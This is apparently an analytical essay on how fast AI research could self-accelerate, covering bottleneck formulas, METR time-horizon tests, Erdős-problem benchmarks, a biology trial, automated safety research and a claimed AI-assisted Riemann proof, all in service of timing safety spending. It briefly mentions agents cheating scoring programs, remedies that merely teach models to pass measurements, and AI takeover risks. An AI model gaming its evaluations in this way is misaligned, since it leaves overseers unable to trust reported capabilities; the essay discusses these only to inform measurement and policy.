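A machine that does research could raise output in every industry that uses its discoveries. Unlike a machine that drives lorries, it could also help build a better version of itself, because some of its discoveries could make the next machine better at research. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before and because research needs more than thinking.

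The pace matters for budgets because faster progress leaves less time for work that nobody can hurry, such as training safety researchers. If AI progress triples in speed, a danger that was six years away arrives in two.

### The feedback loop

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, describes the loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which then produces better AI. Research effort also depends on the computing power available for experiments, and Davidson asks whether the loop would keep speeding up even if computing power stayed the same.

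It would speed up if each doubling of research effort yielded more than a doubling of effective research labour, which counts both how many AI researchers are running and how good they are. In the simplest version, AI does all the research and effort means the total put in so far:

effective research labour = (total research effort so far)^r.

The exponent r is the number of times labour doubles when effort doubles once. Suppose the first doubling of labour takes 12 months. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If r is a half, they take 24, 48 and 96 months, and the explosion dies out. No value of r can hold forever, since software can't improve without limit, but the limit may be far off. By one rough measure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), language models need 100,000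 times as much computation as a human brain to learn.

Nobody knows r for AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite studies of several kinds of software in which doubling the research effort generally more than doubled performance, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Cunningham and colleagues start from a similar ratio of 1, because the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability has been falling to about a third each year while research effort has been tripling. But other estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency at the largest scale range from 2.5 times to 10 times, partly because they cover different stages of training. With the same growth in research effort, those estimates would put the ratio between 0.8 and 2.1, so progress could either slow down or accelerate.

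Davidson expects that automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster, even if the feedback loop caused no further acceleration. He thinks society couldn't handle even that pace.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from AI research to technology as a whole. They think AI will probably match humanity's combined research effort within two decades, meaning that it could do almost all the thinking that whole research projects require. They also think it more likely than not that AI would then produce a century of technological progress in under ten years.

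The estimate depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability has been falling tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run such systems grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends multiply the number of AI researchers that could be run by 25 each year. Even in the conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

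They assume that doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because discoveries get harder to make as a field advances and researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress, and that a ten-million-fold increase would produce more than 300 years' worth.

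Much faster technological change would be hard to manage, as a comparison with history illustrates. If the events after 1925 had happened ten times faster, the Manhattan Project would have taken three months, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. AI advisers might help with such decisions, but people and parliaments would still need time to understand the advice.

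AI takeover is only one of the "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Moorhouse list. A small group could use loyal robot soldiers and officials to seize a country and hold it without needing anyone's support. Terrorists or governments could get cheaper bioweapons or huge swarms of tiny armed drones. Automated factories could build far larger nuclear arsenals. Governments would also have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights, who may claim resources in space, and how to protect public debate from extremely persuasive machines. The list also includes the chance of great abundance, which societies could waste or let a few people keep.

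Some of this preparation could be left until a well-behaved superintelligence can do it better. Searching for new drugs by hand has little lasting value if AI will soon be much better at it, and defences against distant technologies such as nanotechnology can mostly wait. Other preparation should start now, because a coup could come before the AI that might help prevent it, and treaties take years to negotiate. Some deals are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but the eventual winner would have no reason to offer such a deal.

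One suggestion is to speed up software progress now, so that there is less room for a sudden jump later. That would mean spending on stronger AI, which is the rival proposal to spending on safety.

### What unlimited labour can't do

A formula that economists often use to combine two inputs makes the objection about bottlenecks more exact:

research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

L is research labour and K is computing power, each measured relative to today's level of 1. The coefficients of ½ give them equal weight. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ falls, the scarcer input limits the result more.

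Suppose computing power stays at 1 while AI makes labour unlimited. If ρ is −1, the labour term shrinks to zero and leaves (½)^(−1), which is 2, so unlimited labour can only double research effort. If ρ is −0.25, the result is (½)^(−4), which is 16, so research effort can increase up to sixteenfold.

| Research labour | Effort if ρ = −1 | Effort if ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.7 |
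| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 |

Equal weights may overstate the importance of labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. If labour is given a weight of one third, the limits fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 16 to about 5.

The formula shows a weakness in the estimate of a century's progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by assuming that AI would need ten times as much research effort as before. If labour and equipment are poor substitutes, this fixed penalty is too small, because past some point more labour adds almost nothing. With equal weights and a fixed amount of equipment, a 600-fold increase is possible only if ρ is above about −0.11.

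They partly answer this by arguing that the equipment would not stay fixed. Companies would have strong reasons to build more of it, and robots could eventually run experiments in parallel. AI could also put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments, and could replace others with simulations. They add that even if medicine stood still, a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computing and other fields that need few experiments. This is plausible, but progress would then be very uneven across fields. Building the laboratories and robots would also take time, which a government could use to prepare.

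Economists have tried to measure ρ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how AI companies responded when the price of researchers changed relative to the price of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A proper experiment would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose a far cheaper survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

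Newer evidence counts against the tightest limits. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. Davidson argues that this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, because the labour supply had sped up but the growth of computing power had not. The formula supports this argument, since with equal weights no finite amount of labour could double research effort if ρ is −1, but a roughly fivefold increase would be enough if ρ is −0.25. Davidson still thinks computing power could become the limit a little later, which he always found the most plausible version of the objection.

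Some new methods may also work only in larger models. If so, AI researchers could discover better algorithms and still have to wait for bigger data centres before the algorithms were of much use.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

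return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1, as above. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests. On this index the last number is about 6.5, so the remaining number must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

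To see how close the industry is to a self-sustaining acceleration, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is too little for the acceleration to sustain itself. That would have taken a gain of roughly tenfold. Even the fourfold figure is very probably an overestimate, according to the paper.

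The result is an average over the whole period, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If the entire fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, already above the threshold. The paper says that the response is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A note for METR (2026) by two of the same researchers calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

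An acceleration could also be narrow. AI may get much better at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at choosing research questions. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one stage needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" and think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

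Their calculation also leaves out the effect of money, which they expect to be slower. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more chips, so computing power may limit research less in three years than it does today. This wider loop could also meet resistance. The paper reports that local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

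### Weak links in the economy

The same kind of formula gives a much more modest forecast for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks that people or machines can do. Each task is essential, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. For example, software is about 2% of American GDP. If ρ is −1, an infinite supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer, because people would still need houses, meals and surgery.

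Jones and Tonetti calculate that the productivity of American businesses would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, and little came from faster machines alone. In their forecast, if AI continues this pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. They also simulate an economy in which every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks.

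These dates deserve little trust. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". Their critics mostly object to the assumptions about the future. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), a personal blog, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

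MacAskill and Moorhouse count discoveries, while Jones and Tonetti count goods and services, so their figures conflict less than they appear to. AI could produce decades of progress in mathematics while hospitals and building sites changed slowly. Conversable Economist (2026), reviewing another of Jones's papers, similarly accepts very rapid progress in AI but expects only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

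Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring forward its risks. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make the economy grow much faster, but an attacker only has to break one. Somebody could use an AI that surpassed people at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it were no help with building houses. A government that waited for AI to raise measured growth before responding could therefore respond too late.

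### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the benefits or the dangers will come so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption takes longest, especially where mistakes can kill, because organisations have to change their rules, habits and training. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

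Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same caution to research. The number of papers on machine learning had been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas, and for decades they neglected the neural networks that today's AI depends on. *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) extends this to all of science, where the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that producing papers faster won't help if something else limits progress, just as adding lanes to a road won't shorten a queue caused by a tollbooth. Experiments, peer review and the time people need to absorb new ideas could all be such limits.

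Too many mediocre papers could make the good ones hard to find and slow a field down. This argument goes further than the bottleneck formula, in which more labour may add very little but never does harm. It is strong for fields in which scientists earn promotion by publishing and nobody can quickly check the results. It is weaker for AI research, because companies can test directly whether a new method makes training cheaper. AI research has also progressed by a measure that does not depend on the number of papers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match an early measure of GPT-2's performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

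Slow adoption may also protect society less than Narayanan and Kapoor hope. An AI company can use a new model in its own research long before hospitals trust it, so the feedback loop doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. Criminals can also use a model without waiting for a safety regulator to approve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, including better defences against cyberattacks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and research into how people use AI in practice. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies or governments, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few organisations that might fail. Much of this would be useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly, which is a large advantage when forecasters disagree.

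This approach overlaps considerably with the preparations favoured by people who worry about an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose much the same defences against disease as Shulman and Thornley, plus ultraviolet lighting to disinfect indoor air, and someone who sees AI as normal technology could support all of them. The two sides disagree about disasters from which society couldn't recover or learn. Ng's comparison with aviation is also weakest for such disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controls such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs can keep people in charge of very capable systems. Companies would still have to build those controls and prove that they work before the systems became too capable to test safely.

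### How early the money is needed

If the feedback loop accelerates, the harm from delay grows very quickly. In the earlier example, suppose a government notices the danger after the first doubling, at 12 months, and takes two years to approve and spend the money. By then, AI research labour has reached 4 times its starting level if r is a half, 8 times if r is 1, and about 68 times if r is 2. In the fastest case, the government would be paying for safety tests of systems that had long since been replaced.

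An accelerating loop is also a reason to save some of the money. AI systems might do much of the safety research, and a dollar would then buy far more research than it does today. But somebody would have to check the work, which requires trained people and reliable tests from the start. A sensible plan for this case would pay for the people, tests and agreements early and reserve computing power for AI to use later.

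If computing power is the bottleneck, governments get more warning, because companies can't hide the building of enormous data centres for long. But the bottleneck would also slow safety research, which needs computing power for its own experiments. If safety researchers' grants come late, they might have to bid against companies for scarce chips.

The weak-link models suggest that different kinds of spending should start at different times. Support for workers who lose their jobs could grow gradually as automation spreads. Banks, power grids and virology laboratories need protection before AI becomes good enough to attack them, however slowly the economy is growing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to take a long time to change, which is another reason to start this work soon, but not a reason for a crash programme.

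A government that can't tell which model is right could start with a moderate budget and commit to spending much more if the loop strengthened. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. Another could be the threshold of 15% a point that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Neither would work without better information from the companies, which publish almost nothing on how much computing power their AI researchers use. A trigger set at the 15% threshold might also come too late, because that is the point at which the acceleration can sustain itself. The extra spending would therefore have to start at a lower figure.

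## Controlled tests of AI against human researchers

A government that promised to spend more once AI reached some level of research ability would need to measure that ability without relying on AI companies' claims. Controlled tests are the obvious candidate. Every system gets the same tasks, the criteria for success are fixed, and in the better tests skilled people attempt the tasks too.

### How to measure a time horizon

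METR runs the best-known of these tests, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, because a single very slow attempt distorts this less than it would an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

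An AI agent, which is a model with tools that works through a task in many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program and rescores them. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, is h × (¼)^(1/β). If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

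An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster. It doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job, because the people METR times are new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the code would need less time. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that vary a lot. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

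Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper, where METR acknowledges that its tasks involve no other agents to bargain or compete with and rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources. Witkin also thinks the sample of people is too small and unrepresentative. These are good reasons to distrust the comparison between machines and people. They are weaker reasons to distrust comparisons between models, because an unrealistic task can still show that a newer model is better. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops when the scoring considers the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

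### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's test was running short of tasks hard enough for the newest models. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. METR needs a model to fail plenty of tasks in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 failed too few. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the test has fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans need for the long tasks are more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

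On 20 November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test suite includes some open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year.

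This is faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data because METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had only a few successful attempts and others had none. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could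 be 17 hours or 92. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same.

No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and METR would probably be underestimating the growth.

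Measurement will get harder if the trend continues, partly because it will cost more. A month-long task takes about 160 hours, so at $150 an hour each human attempt would cost $24,000. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks would cost $3.6 million. At the current rate, the horizon would grow from a week to a month in about seven months, so the new tasks might be out of date soon after the last person finished them. Still, $3.6 million is far less than any of the budgets economists have proposed for AI safety, and without some such measurement a government could not tell when to raise its budget.

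Tests may also overstate how well AI does real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that take two to four hours, far less than a working week. Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts are badly misleading. METR similarly conceded in its assessment of Anthropic that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

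### Problems with answers and problems without

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison of set tasks with open ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems with known answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) put the best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest level, at about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98%. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections do not explain such a large rise. Tier 4 is now of little use for telling the best models apart.

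Epoch AI's next test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), used problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 of the 652 still open as the most interesting and apparently difficult. He judged that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet. A problem counted as solved only if a model gave a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

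GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The same model scored 98% on problems with known answers and 3% on open ones. Some of that drop is to be expected. If a mathematician has already solved a problem, existing methods are enough to solve it, and the model only has to find and apply them. An open problem may need a method that doesn't exist yet.

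But the fall exaggerates the gap, because the second test required much more work for each answer. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a deep result that the 18-page paper could cite. A model might have a good idea for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while writing the proof in Lean.

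More money helped. Epoch let the same version of Astra try again with bigger budgets and different set-ups, and across all attempts it solved five of the problems at least once. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but most attempts failed, so the total bill was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. With eleven times the money, Astra therefore solved two and a half times as many problems. This slightly overstates the diminishing returns, because some of the money went on solving the same problem again, six times in one case.

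By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. This is a much higher rate than 2 in 68, and it came within two months, but the two figures measure different things. A company that announces its successes rarely says how many problems it tried, how often, or at what cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom wanted every model to face the same problems alone and on the same budget, so that failures count too.

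No group of mathematicians took the Erdős test under the same limits, so it can't show how Astra compares with a person who has $300 and three days. It does show that AI sometimes surpasses people in the sense of producing a single result that nobody had reached, though in September 2026 it rarely did so on problems of this quality. Even these results were on questions that a human expert had chosen and that could be scored very clearly.

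### Research that no program can mark

METR's November update included tasks without that advantage. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

This weakness is plausibly due to how the models are trained. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. It works best when a computer can check the answer at once, and it is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because a choice may take years to prove good or bad. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that the acceleration may not be general.

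A score of zero, however, doesn't show how close the models came to succeeding. Their designs may have been hopeless, or they may have fallen just short of what METR's staff could use. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside its main suite, starting from different levels, and models went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in little more than a year. Anyone who argues that poor judgement will be a lasting barrier needs evidence that models' judgement is improving slowly, and one round of tests can't provide that.

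*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) came closer to testing whole research projects. The team gave agents the research questions behind unpublished AI papers, so the models could not have learned the answers from published work. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The original authors reviewed the two results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

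Engineering takes up a large part of a working researcher's time, so an AI that does all of it is already valuable. But completing an experiment doesn't guarantee a finding that an expert would accept. Two case studies are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge harshly anyone who answers their study's question differently. The case studies are more informative about where the agents failed than about how often. People also supplied the questions, so the agents didn't have to do one of the hardest parts of research.

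### Novices in a biology laboratory

The tests described so far all took place on computers. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living cells, to test whether help from AI models made 153 novices better at practical biology. The models had no significant effect on the main outcome.

The trial matters to the argument about spending because one of the most common fears is that AI will let an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. It is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, however well they scored on written biology questions. But a trial of this size can find no significant difference even when AI has a sizeable effect. For example, if the trial had two equal groups, and 10% of people succeeded without AI and 20% with it, there would be only about a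 40% chance of finding a significant difference.

The models in the trial are also old now. Time horizons on METR's software tasks have grown more than tenfold since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Laboratory help may not have improved as much, because skill with pipettes and cell cultures comes partly from practice, and a model that writes better code doesn't necessarily give better advice about a contaminated dish. Finding out would require running the trial again. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist with bad intentions might gain much more from a model, or might gain less because she already knows most of what it could tell her.

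Repeating the test with current models would cost very little compared with the programmes it could inform. The result would matter more for urgent measures aimed at AI itself, such as limits on who may ask a model about viruses, than for defences against disease, which the risk of natural pandemics largely justifies anyway.

### Can computing power buy safety research?

Automated researchers could ease the shortage of people that would limit what a large safety budget could achieve. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) tested this idea on safety work. They compared automated researchers, which mitigated ten alignment failures, with 28 human researchers.

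This is the most direct evidence so far that money can buy safety research without going through a university first. It answers the commenter who could not see how to buy AI safety, at least for one kind of work. If a developer can describe a failure and measure whether a change has reduced it, they can pay for computing power and have many automated researchers look for a remedy at once.

The condition is hard to meet, though, because somebody has to discover the failure and check that the remedy has not merely taught the model to pass the measurement. METR's update suggests that AI is still poor at discovering failures. Designing tests that reveal what a model can do is a large part of safety research, and it is the task on which METR's staff found nothing they could use. If finding failures and checking remedies take up half of a human researcher's time, automating everything else can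 at most double what each researcher achieves. That would be very welcome, but it wouldn't let a government buy as much safety as it liked.

The price of automated research is another limit, which METR has tried to measure. It gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a person needs roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work, to make the training another 1% faster, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on a run. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People would have achieved the same gains for about $2,500 and $3,750, respectively. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

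METR uses such results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy only below that budget. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest is a harsh test because so many people had already found the easy improvements, whereas safety research has had far less attention. Newer models may also do much better. But the Erdős attempts showed a similar pattern, in which a success was cheap and extra spending mostly led to more failures.

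A safety budget could take advantage of this by spreading computing power over many separate problems instead of concentrating it on a few. That would require a long list of well-described failures to work on, and for now people have to write most of it. Funding researchers first will therefore make spending on computing power more effective.

### Which decisions can rest on a test

A clear scoring rule makes a test artificial as a guide to research, but it suits some of the dangers, such as cyberattack. A hacker knows at once whether an attempt to break into a bank's network has worked, and an AI trained on tasks with instant, certain feedback is likely to be good at this kind of work. METR's cybersecurity tasks are therefore probably better evidence about the danger of cyberattack than its software tasks are about the automation of science. But they lack a defender who notices the intruder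 and responds, so the damage an attack would do depends on things outside the test, including how much the bank has spent on security.

In the controlled tests, choosing good research questions and recognising when an idea has failed are either left to humans or done poorly by AI. These abilities matter more for an AI takeover or a self-sustaining acceleration, because an AI that improved itself without people would need both. A week-long time horizon is a strong reason to pay for cyber defence and better tests, but a much weaker reason to mobilise a country as if for war.

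A controlled test also can't show whether AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest as the trigger for emergency measures. That depends on what the researchers do all day and how much of it they hand over to AI, which only the companies' own records can reveal.

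## AI results in mathematics and the natural sciences

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 open Erdős problems in its official test. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The announcement supports the premise that AI will surpass human scientists, but how strongly depends on what Claude did itself and whether the same ability works outside mathematics.

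### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 is about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum only makes sense for some values of s, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. Equivalently, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, which is well under the square root of one million, 1,000. Such examples can't show that the estimate stays this accurate for every larger x, so mathematicians wanted a proof.

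*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's four-page note on how he and Claude divided the work. They built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method relies on polynomials with repeated zeros, such as (x − 2)³, which equals zero three times over at 2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge writes that he chose two ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, then found the right setting for trying them on the real one. This led the pair to imitate repetition with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

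Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) credits Claude, while *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (Hindustan Times) credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. Alpöge says the toy problem "led us" to it. He is clearer about the end of the work, where he says Claude "far outpaced me".

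Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Anthropic could find out by giving other number theorists the same model and budget. For now, the proof shows that an expert working with AI can reach a single result that no one else had managed to prove. It is much weaker evidence that AI can run a whole research project, since Alpöge chose the problem and the first approach.

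Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it was working on the hypothesis with Claude but didn't expect the methods to lead to a proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that in October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. This surprise weakens any plan to postpone safety spending until experts see a breakthrough coming, though it doesn't prove that experts usually underestimate AI, because people remember the problems that were solved early and forget those that weren't.

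### What a Lean check guarantees

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files but no paper, because a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. He admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument and that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding it. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. The Xena blog, which helps mathematicians learn Lean, explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) why people still have to ask four questions about the code, especially if AI wrote it.

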